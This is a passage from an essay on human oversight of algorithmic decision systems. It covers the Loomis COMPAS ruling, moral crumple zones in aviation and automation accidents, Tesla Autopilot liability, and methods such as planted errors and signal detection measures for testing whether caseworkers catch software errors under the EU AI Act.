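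### Risk scores that may not decide the sentence

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, which rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

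Loomis appealed on three grounds. The company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret, so he could not check its accuracy. The scores described groups of offenders, while he had a right to an individual sentence. They also took his sex into account. The supreme court rejected the appeal, but accepted that a sentence determined by COMPAS would raise constitutional problems. It therefore set limits on how judges may use the scores:

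- They may not use them to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- They may not treat them as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community.
- They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

The court's approval thus depended almost entirely on the judge's ability to disregard the score. Wisconsin had not yet completed a study of how well COMPAS predicted reoffending among its own population. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused a brief from the tool's maker. It gave trial judges a written list of cautions and left them to decide how much weight to give a formula that the court itself did not understand.

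#### Is the ruling contradictory?

Green thinks the ruling is circular. If judges may use a score only when they would have passed the same sentence without it, they have no reason to use it, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

One could defend the court by distinguishing a factor that decides a case alone from one that changes the outcome only in combination with others. Suppose a judge rules out probation when the reasons against it add up to ten points. The crime counts for four, the criminal record for four and a high risk score for three. The total is 11, so the offender goes to prison. Without the risk score it would have been eight, so the score changed the outcome, though it could never have ruled out probation alone. A court could allow this without contradicting itself, much as it allows a witness's testimony to complete a case that the other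 evidence could not prove.

The court instead upheld Loomis's sentence by relying on the trial judge's later statement that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. By that standard Green is right, since a score is acceptable only if it had no effect. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote a separate opinion to try to clarify that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. But she defined considering as weighing the score along with other factors, and any factor a judge actually weighs can change the sentence.

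The court's list of permitted uses adds to the confusion. Judges may use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, but not to determine whether someone goes to prison. The two rules are consistent if judges may use a score only in the offender's favor, but the court did not say that. Judges may also use COMPAS to set conditions of probation, such as drug testing. Green's objection is much weaker there because the score can change the conditions without sending anyone to prison.

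It is also hard to know whether the trial judge was right about his own reasoning. He mentioned COMPAS prominently at sentencing and discounted it only when Loomis challenged the sentence. The crime and the record may well have led him to the same sentence without the score. But participants in Green and Chen's experiment could not tell how a risk score had affected them, and an appeal court that accepts a judge's word about a score's influence has no way to check it.

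### Precise when praised, a "second opinion" when criticised

The Austrian Public Employment Service used a similar defence for an algorithm meant to inform decisions about help for job seekers. According to Green, who draws on research by Doris Allhutter and colleagues, the agency praised the algorithm as objective and precise. When the public objected, it described the algorithm as a mere "second opinion" that required human review.

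Both descriptions could be true, because a forecast can be accurate across thousands of people and wrong about one of them. But people usually expect a second opinion to involve a fresh examination of the case, and a caseworker who sees the algorithm's answer first and has a few minutes to confirm it doesn't provide that. Green mainly objects that an agency can switch between the two descriptions. Managers can take credit for adopting the algorithm when it does well and blame the caseworker for not stepping in when it does badly.

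In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of reassurance to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues and keeps quiet about the harm it does. Humanwashing means using phrases such as "human in the loop" to make a system look as good as possible, without explaining what the human does or whether it helps.

Some critics object to the metaphor of the loop itself. In a robot's control loop, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to motors, and the sensors pick up the result. A person in that loop can see what an instruction did and correct it. Benefits decisions usually lack this feedback, because the caseworker who refuses a claim may never learn what happened to the family. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" means only being kept informed, usually without having to do anything. A company can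 use the phrase in this sense while customers imagine someone who can see and correct the results.

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues also argue that this gave companies an incentive to say that a human was in the loop without being more specific. The EU withdrew the proposal, so any such incentive came only from the expectation that it would become law. Their paper is a short argument about language, and they have not yet measured how often companies do this or whether the public believes it. They suggest that people who encounter the phrase ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports that. A company that can't answer may be sincere and never have checked, but its customers are no better protected.

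### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can protect the technology by taking the blame for failures they had limited power to prevent. Such an operator is called a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This can result, without anyone planning it, from how engineers divide up control and how journalists report accidents.

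Elish's main example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that reading, so control passed to the pilots, and the flight computers stopped preventing dangerous manoeuvres. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

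Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, and Elish accepts that these pilots should have had the knowledge and time to do so. But the plane's design made this harder. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose was extremely high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again, so the correct action set off the warning. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

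French investigators found several causes, including the feedback from the plane's systems and the crew's training and response. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes on this model, though not yet on this plane.

Certification rules encourage the same conclusion. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly under these rules if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be found at fault. Elish acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer.

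#### The court that blamed only the companies

In 2023 a French court cleared Air France and Airbus. It found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). But on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. Airways reports that the court called the accident a "foretold catastrophe" that the companies could have prevented by dealing sooner with the icing and with inadequate pilot training.

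The judges held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. Each fine is less than €1,000 per death. Airbus (2026) is appealing to France's highest court and points out that the public prosecutor had not supported a conviction.

The conviction is a serious counterexample to the idea that operators always get the blame, though it took 17 years. It may also put too little blame on the pilots. Elish's account depends only on the pilots having shared control with the people who designed the plane and trained its crew, so it allows that the pilots did something wrong too.

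#### When operators escape blame

Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident makes headlines at once and the operator visibly did something that seems foolish in hindsight.

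A benefits caseworker who stopped a family's payments even though the payslips were in the file looks careless. People who read about the case will not see the other 499 files the caseworker had to finish that day.

### Who chose the system and who was punished

In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The crew steered with touch screens that could pass control from one station to another. The captain wanted one sailor to steer and another to control the speed, but the crew accidentally moved both tasks to the second sailor's station. The first sailor, whose wheel no longer controlled the ship, reported that it had lost its steering. The crew then slowed only one of the two propeller shafts, which turned the ship towards the tanker.

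The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the accident mainly on the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had left the crew with too little training. It also criticised the controls. The Navy had chosen those controls, but it prosecuted the captain and a chief petty officer who was responsible for training sailors to use the controls. Both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, but punishing them could not have fixed the screens. The Navy also dismissed senior commanders and later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers.

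#### The wrongful arrest in Detroit

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for shoplifting after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to an image of the thief. Green calls it the first known American arrest caused by faulty facial recognition. Representatives of all three companies behind the software blamed the people who used it. The police chief said on national television that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". He blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and added that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined.

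Green replies that police leaders and the companies had made the more important decisions. They had introduced a poorly tested technology, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in the American city with the largest share of Black residents, where many people had opposed it. The police chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

At that rate, 24 of every 25 matches point to the wrong person. A match might still be a useful lead if a detective checks where the person was at the time, but an arrest based on the match alone will nearly always be a mistake. The chief was therefore right that the investigation was terrible. He also ran the department that gave detectives a tool with that error rate and didn't make sure they checked its matches.

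Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone on a facial recognition match alone. They also may not put someone in a photo line-up solely because the software picked them out, since a witness may choose the same lookalike. The city agreed to train officers and to audit earlier cases in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. These rules do much more than disciplining two officers would, because they bind every detective and specify what further evidence is needed. But Detroit kept the software, and Green thinks only a ban on police facial recognition would prevent such harm.

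### Do courts now hold the manufacturer liable?

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability. American courts have had to deal with liability most directly in cases involving self-driving technology, because a driver who supervises the software is a human on the loop with a legal duty to take over.

When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault and suggested that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's original automatic braking was switched off while Uber's software controlled the car. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver, who may have been watching a video, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

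A case against Tesla ended differently. According to Insurance Journal (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. He dropped a phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The car killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that it should not have to pay for what a distracted driver did.

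In August 2025 a jury disagreed and found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, Carscoops reports. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jurors decided that the design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make the driver inattentive. They awarded $42.6 million in compensation from Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims, and Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement.

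The jury held the driver mostly responsible, but it rejected the argument that because drivers must watch the road, the manufacturer has no duty to design for those who don't. Elish quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoting a 2015 version of the software as "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", while insisting that drivers remained responsible. A company that sells a product partly by promoting how little attention it needs can expect some customers to be less careful.

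#### The appeal and the settlements

The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) led a group of business organisations in asking the appeal court to overturn the verdict. They object that it would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. According to 快科技's Chinese-language report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or limit the punitive part to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. A Florida bill to restrict the liability of companies that make such systems failed in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor could reintroduce it.

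Tesla has since settled other cases, including one over a driver who died in 2023 when a Model S on Autopilot hit a parked fire engine in California. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed the family to argue that Tesla had deceived customers, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The confidential settlement in September 2026 may have compensated the family well, but it meant that no jury decided how much of the blame belonged to the driver.

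Product liability may not help people who lose a benefit or a job because of a bad score. Their harm is usually financial, they didn't buy the software, and they may not know who made it. In Europe, data protection law gives them another route. The SCHUFA ruling made a credit agency answerable for a score even though a bank, not the agency, refused the loan. Courts can therefore move responsibility back towards the people who design and deploy a system, but so far whether they do depends heavily on the kind of harm and the country.

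### Reasons to keep a named person

Organisations can still have good reason to name a person on their decisions. If a letter gives a caseworker's telephone number, the claimant can call and explain what the file leaves out. Robodebt's letters gave no such number. The caseworker must also be able to reopen the decision, because otherwise the claimant can only complain.

Respect for the dignity of the person affected is another reason to keep a human reviewer, and Green's evidence about errors doesn't refute it. A prisoner may reasonably want a judge to listen before passing sentence, even if software would be equally accurate. But this argument depends on the judge listening. A signature from someone who never opened the file could be more insulting than a letter stating that a computer made the decision.

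Sometimes the human is at fault. In Texas, a Tesla drove into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. If operators could always blame the system, they would have less reason to be careful. Elish also considers it reasonable to hold humans accountable, since a machine cannot answer to society, but objects that "human error" nearly always refers to the operator, even though designers and managers are human too.

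Dividing responsibility, as the Florida jury did, seems fairer than looking for one culprit, and a benefits agency could do the same when it investigates a mistake. If a caseworker had an hour, could see the payslips and was free to pay the claim, but didn't bother to look, the caseworker deserves most of the blame. If the agency allowed 50 seconds for each file, the manager who set that target deserves most of the blame, even though the caseworker signed the letter.

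## How to test whether human oversight works

Before an agency blames a caseworker for a wrong decision, it should find out whether the caseworker could have prevented it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that overseers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The last column of the table suggests how a benefits agency could check each one.

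| Condition | What the overseer needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | Override a test claim and see whether the payment changes |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know what to do about it | Give a caseworker a file and ask what could be wrong with the score and where they would look |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | Compare how many errors caseworkers catch in the first and last hours of a shift |
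| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Read the staff targets, and find out what happened to the last ten people who overrode the software |

In this account, the first three conditions amount to moral responsibility. It is therefore hard to justify blaming a caseworker who does not meet all three, and such a caseworker is also a poor safeguard.

An inspector should try the controls instead of just reading about them. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. Intentions are the hardest to check. Nearly every caseworker will say that they want to catch mistakes, so the targets they work under are better evidence.

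In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the knowledge condition into whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. For example, a payslip showing late wages may be missing from the file, or the caseworker may not open it, or may open it and mistake three months' pay for one month's. Each problem needs a different remedy. Gaube and colleagues also offer a template for recording who oversees what. When they tried it on a hiring system, they found that there could be a gap in responsibility between two official overseers.

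Such inspections can show that oversight will fail, but not that it will succeed. The doctors in the heart-sound trial could reject any recommendation and replay every recording, yet many still followed a broken system. Sterz and colleagues could reply that these doctors lacked epistemic access, since they didn't realise the system had failed, but nobody would have discovered that by inspecting the room. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", and an agency can only establish that by looking at the decisions.

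### Why the override rate is a poor measure

The share of outputs that reviewers override is the easiest figure to collect, but it does not show how many errors they miss. Suppose two agencies each review 1,000 decisions, and the reviewer in each overrides ten. The first agency's software is 99 per cent accurate, and its reviewer has found all ten errors. The second agency's software is 80 per cent accurate, and its inattentive reviewer has found only ten of the 200 errors, leaving 190 wrong decisions in place.

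The override rate depends on three things:

override rate = *eH* + (1 − *e*)*F*

where *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false-alarm rate. The first agency has 0.01 × 1 and the second has 0.2 × 0.05, with no false alarms in either, and both come to 0.01. To tell the agencies apart, an investigator has to measure the software's error rate and the reviewer's hit rate as well. Checking the overrides would not be enough, because all ten are right in both agencies. The difference lies in the 990 decisions on which the reviewer and the software agreed.

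The rate can still serve as an alarm. If it drops from 5 to 1 per cent in a month when nobody has changed the software, a manager should ask why.

### Slipping known errors into the queue

Airport security has a way to measure hit rates during ordinary work. Software adds false images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A benefits agency could do something similar:

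1. Choose closed claims whose right answer is certain, for instance because an appeal settled it.
2. Add errors of the kinds that the software really makes, such as treating three months of late wages as one month's income. Make some visible on the score sheet and others only in a payslip.
3. Put these claims into the normal queue under new names, a few a day, and make sure that no real payment depends on them.
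4. Count how many the caseworkers correct, then tell them which claims were planted.

The mix of errors in the second step helps explain a bad result. If caseworkers catch the errors on the score sheet but miss those in the payslips, they are probably not opening the payslips.

Telling caseworkers whether they caught the planted errors may also improve their work. Kasneci and Kasneci use "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. They argue that months of satisfactory use can increase people's reliance, while serious failures are too rare to correct it. Planted errors let caseworkers see failures more often, without harming anyone.

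If caseworkers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is roughly

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.078

or 8 percentage points either way, so the true hit rate is probably between 72 and 88 per cent. Halving the margin would take 400 planted errors. If four caseworkers share the original 100, each gets 25, and the margin for each person grows to about 16 points. The test can therefore judge the team, but it can hardly tell a good caseworker from a mediocre one.

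An agency with 2,000 claims a day could plant 100 errors in two weeks by adding one for every 200 claims. At the same rate, a small lender with ten applications a day would need about eight years. The lender could plant errors more often, but a reviewer who finds a mistake every hour will probably look harder than one who finds one every month.

### Rechecking decisions on which everyone agreed

Planted errors only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of. To find others, the agency can take a random sample of claims where the caseworker accepted the software's output, and give a second caseworker plenty of time to decide them again. The second caseworker must not see the output or the first decision. A third person then settles any disagreements.

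In a sample of 300 such claims, the agency with the 80 per cent accurate software should find about 58 wrong decisions. Rechecking works much less well when the software seldom makes mistakes, which is when planted errors are most useful. If the reviewer at the agency with the 99 per cent accurate software accepted everything unread, the sample would contain about three errors on average, and about one sample in 20 would contain none, the same result a perfect reviewer would produce.

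The agency should also have someone recheck the overrides, since the number of correct overrides minus the number of incorrect ones gives the caseworkers' net effect on accuracy. Rechecking is much cheaper than a trial of the whole workflow, but it can't show what detained defendants would have done if released, or how well caseworkers would decide without the software. To find out the latter, the agency has to hide the software's output on randomly chosen claims and compare the results with those for claims where caseworkers saw it.

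Logs of how long each caseworker spent on a claim and which documents they opened are easy to collect, but they are better for identifying bad reviews than for confirming good ones. A caseworker who confirmed a claim in two seconds without opening the payslips did not review it, but having the file open for ten minutes does not prove that a caseworker read it. Logs are more useful alongside planted errors, because they can then show whether the caseworkers who missed an error had opened the document that revealed it.

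### Spotting an error and being willing to act on it

A reviewer may miss errors because they can't recognise them or because they want a lot of evidence before they object. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, distinguish these causes using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint or uncertain signals. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily they report an error, given the evidence they perceive.

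*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard formulas:

- sensitivity: *d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*)
- criterion: *c* = −½ [Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means that the person is better at telling right from wrong outputs, and a higher *c* means that they are more reluctant to override. Here are three caseworkers who review software that gets 900 of 1,000 claims right:

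| Caseworker | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* | Correct decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 | 890 |
| Reluctant | 60% | 3% | 2.1 | 0.8 | 933 |
| Less able | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 870 |

The reluctant caseworker is no better than the eager one at recognising errors and misses twice as many, but improves the agency's decisions overall. The eager caseworker makes them worse, with the same rates as the earlier reviewer who fixed 80 decisions and spoiled 90. An agency that measured only hit rates would rate the eager caseworker higher.

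How reluctant should a caseworker be? The same paper gives a formula for the best threshold, which in words is

(share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (what is at stake in a right output ÷ what is at stake in a wrong one)

If missing an error is as bad as overriding a correct output, and the software is 90 per cent accurate, the caseworker should override only when the evidence is at least nine times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one. In the standard model of signal detection theory, a caseworker with a *d′* of 2.1 who used this threshold would catch only about half the errors, and about 935 of every 1,000 decisions would be correct. If missing an error were three times as bad as a needless override, the threshold would fall to three, and the same caseworker should catch about 70 per cent of errors.

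(With few planted errors, the formulas can break down. A caseworker who catches all ten has a hit rate of 100 per cent, which makes *d′* infinite. The usual correction adds half a hit and one case, which gives 10.5 ÷ 11, or 95 per cent.)

An agency should respond differently when caseworkers miss errors than when they recognise errors but don't report them. Missing errors, or low sensitivity, calls for better information, more time or training. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, for example, reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the way the screen presented the results affected how well they detected errors. If caseworkers recognise errors but don't report them, the cause may be a form that takes five minutes to complete for every rejection, which training won't fix.

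### Can anyone test compliance with Article 14?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify how to prove that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments. A checklist might cover whether there is a stop button or whether somebody has told the overseer about automation bias. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) includes a similar check to confirm that a human operator can take control at any time. Such checks are easy to do and will find a missing button, but a caseworker who has a stop button and knows about automation bias may still miss every error.

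In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while investigators recorded whether they noticed bad outputs and overrode them correctly. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that this takes money and specialists, and that results from one setting may not apply in another. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the experiment after every software update or change of staff. The 2026 version of their paper, *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements*, presents the same trade-off.

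They suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. This could miss the worst cases, because a checklist may give a token reviewer a clear pass. It would probably be better to require experiments wherever an undetected error could do serious harm, and use checklists elsewhere. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, goes further and calls for every high-risk use to be tested for whether people can follow good advice and correct bad advice.

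#### Proving automation bias in court

The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and awareness is a state of mind. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that a warning in the manual is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody has to assess whether the warning worked. If overseers keep accepting wrong outputs, that could itself be evidence of a violation.

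However, they doubt that a court could easily establish this afterwards. A single bad decision rarely proves bias, since the overseer may simply have made a mistake, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be expensive. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the working conditions and check the time stamps for suspiciously quick decisions.

This objection is strong against proving bias in one past case, but much weaker against testing an office in advance. A hundred planted errors provide many observations with known answers, and at ten minutes each would take less than 17 hours of caseworkers' time. Even if an expert needed an hour to prepare each one, a large bank or benefits agency could afford it. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to find it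 too costly. They are probably right about the small lender with ten applications a day.

A poor result would not show who had broken the law. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload. An investigator could repeat the test with the same kinds of planted error but give caseworkers more time. If they then catch 80 per cent of the errors instead of 40, the deployer's workload is probably the main problem. If they still catch only 40 per cent, the investigator should look more closely at the screen, the instructions and the training.

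Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that the Act names only one bias, so providers may design systems that encourage people to reject too many outputs. A test that counted only the wrong outputs overseers caught would reward providers for this. A fair test also has to include correct outputs and count how many the overseers wrongly reject.

### The European standard is still a draft

A technical standard could settle some of these questions. Once the EU has cited a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act's corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, first planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document. Spain's AI agency, AESIA, still listed that document in its guide to oversight in December 2025. By May 2026 the document, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*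 (2026), covered only logging.

Oversight now has its own part of the draft European standard, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft has sections on overloaded overseers, on reviewing who has been given the job, and on functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs. It also has a clause titled "Testing for automation bias", which goes beyond what Article 14 requires. But in DIN's contents list, that clause is on the same page as the clause on awareness and the start of the next topic, so it is unlikely to contain a detailed procedure.

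The draft is mainly for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service, though it also covers oversight measures that deployers carry out. Laux and Ruschemeier had asked for standards that refer to current research and hold both providers and deployers accountable. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance on human oversight, and its comment period ended in February 2026.

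Few of the people these systems affect will have had a say in the standards. The German standards institute charges at least €105.20 for the draft standard on oversight. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up their AI standards. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how such standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

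### Decisions without an agreed right answer

All of these tests require someone to know which outputs are wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring example, taken from Langer, Baum and Schlicker, where this is difficult to judge. Ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the software selects four men and three women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's, below the provider's chosen fairness standard of 80 per cent. Yet one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer could reasonably consider the selection fair. EU discrimination law also depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. An investigator therefore can't say whether an overseer who accepts this list has missed an error.

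Oversight of court decisions is even harder to test. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that only another legal procedure, such as an appeal, can assess whether a judgment was correct.

An investigator can still test the parts of a decision that have right answers. If a defendant's file lists somebody else's conviction, everyone will agree that this is an error. A judge who spots it has read the file, although that doesn't prove the sentence was wise. The investigator could also give the same file to ten judges. If five would send the defendant to prison and five would not, the result depends heavily on which judge gets the case, even if nobody can say which five are right.

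### How testing changes the reviewers

Caseworkers who know they are being tested will be more careful than usual, so a short, announced test will overstate their hit rate. The agency can avoid this by planting a few errors throughout the year and telling staff that it does so, but not when. Any extra care then becomes part of their normal work. They may still learn to recognise the planted claims, perhaps because the invented claimants never telephone, and then the test only measures how well they spot fakes.

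Caseworkers who fear that managers will use the test results and logs to judge them may open documents just so the logs show they did. Reporting results only for the whole team would reduce this fear. The agency would lose little useful information, because each person's result has a margin of error of 16 points either way.

Targets can do more damage than having no test. Suppose a manager worries about rubber-stamping and orders caseworkers to override 5 per cent of outputs. If the software is 99 per cent accurate, a caseworker with 500 claims has about five errors to find but must override 25 outputs, so at least 20 of the overrides will be wrong. A target only for catching errors is no better, because a caseworker can meet it by rejecting every output. A target that also penalises false alarms is harder to cheat, but a manager whose bonus depends on the result could still plant easy errors,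 so someone else should choose the test errors.

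## Rules that govern the whole decision system

A test can show that a benefits agency's caseworkers miss most of the software's errors, but someone still has to require the test and act on the result. Green proposes a scheme called institutional oversight, in which the law regulates an agency's decision to use an algorithm. Before using one for high-stakes decisions, the agency must justify the choice in writing and then get approval from the public or an elected body. Caseworkers may still check individual outputs, but promising that they will is not enough to get approval.

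### The agency has to make its case first

In its written justification, the agency states whether the algorithm should play any part in the decision and, if so, how people should use it.

To answer the first question, the agency starts by checking for red lines, which are uses that are unacceptable however accurate the software is. Green gives police facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. If no red line applies, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A decision needs discretion if its goals are vague or conflict in ways that no rule can settle beforehand. An algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests show it is accurate and fair at this particular task, and if outsiders can examine its code, its training data and how the developers built it. The agency needs stronger evidence of trustworthiness when the stakes are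 higher.

Green combines the two considerations in a table. The uses in italics are not Green's examples.

| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **The algorithm is less trustworthy** | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. *Robodebt* | People decide alone. *COMPAS in Wisconsin sentencing* |
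| **The algorithm is more trustworthy** | The algorithm decides, mainly or alone. *Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease* | People decide, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit. |

Working out what someone earned in a fortnight takes little discretion, but Robodebt's averaging rule did it badly. The table would have let the department use tax data only as far as research showed it helped, perhaps to pick out suspicious files for a compliance officer, as the department was already doing before Robodebt.

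Sentencing requires considerable discretion because a judge has to weigh blame, public safety and the offender's circumstances. COMPAS used a secret formula and Wisconsin had not finished testing the tool, so Green's scheme would have barred the state's judges from using it. Screening a photograph for eye disease has a right answer, and the screening system had passed a trial, so a clinic could let the software decide.

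Bail is harder to place in the table. In the mid-Atlantic city where 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. That makes bail close to a pure prediction, which Green would mostly leave to a trustworthy algorithm. If the law also required judges to consider a defendant's job and children, the same algorithm would move to the right-hand column and judges would decide. Lawmakers therefore have to settle what a decision is for before anyone can use the table. People who consider pretrial risk scores unjust would draw a red line against them before reaching that stage.

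#### Evidence that the human review works

Green would presume that human review does not work until someone shows that it does. If the agency wants people and software to work together, Green would require evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that using it improves their decisions. The agency or the developer would first run quick experiments with members of the public to find where the collaboration fails and try remedies, then test the people who will do the job. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

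This is the most important part of the proposal, and in 2022 Green found no policy that required such tests before use. The experiments with the public are the weakest part. They can show that a screen is confusing, but Allegheny's hotline workers caught wrong scores partly because they could hear the caller and open the county's records. Participants in an online experiment would have had neither. If an agency can afford only one experiment, it should probably test its own caseworkers.

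#### Approval by the public

In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and waits for approval. Green's model for cities is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. A department that wants to use surveillance technology must first send the city council a report on the technology's uses, effects and governance. The council discusses the report at a public meeting and approves or rejects the proposal.

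Green suggests that state and federal agencies use something like the American notice-and-comment procedure. An agency announces a proposed rule, takes comments and explains how it addressed them in the final rule, and courts can check that it did so. This is weaker than a council vote because the agency still makes the decision, but it would at least have forced Robodebt's designers to reply publicly to anyone who asked whether averaging was lawful.

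### Say what the person is for

Green first asks whether to use an algorithm. Crootof and colleagues take no collective position on that question, but make three recommendations for legislators who have already decided to put a person in the loop.

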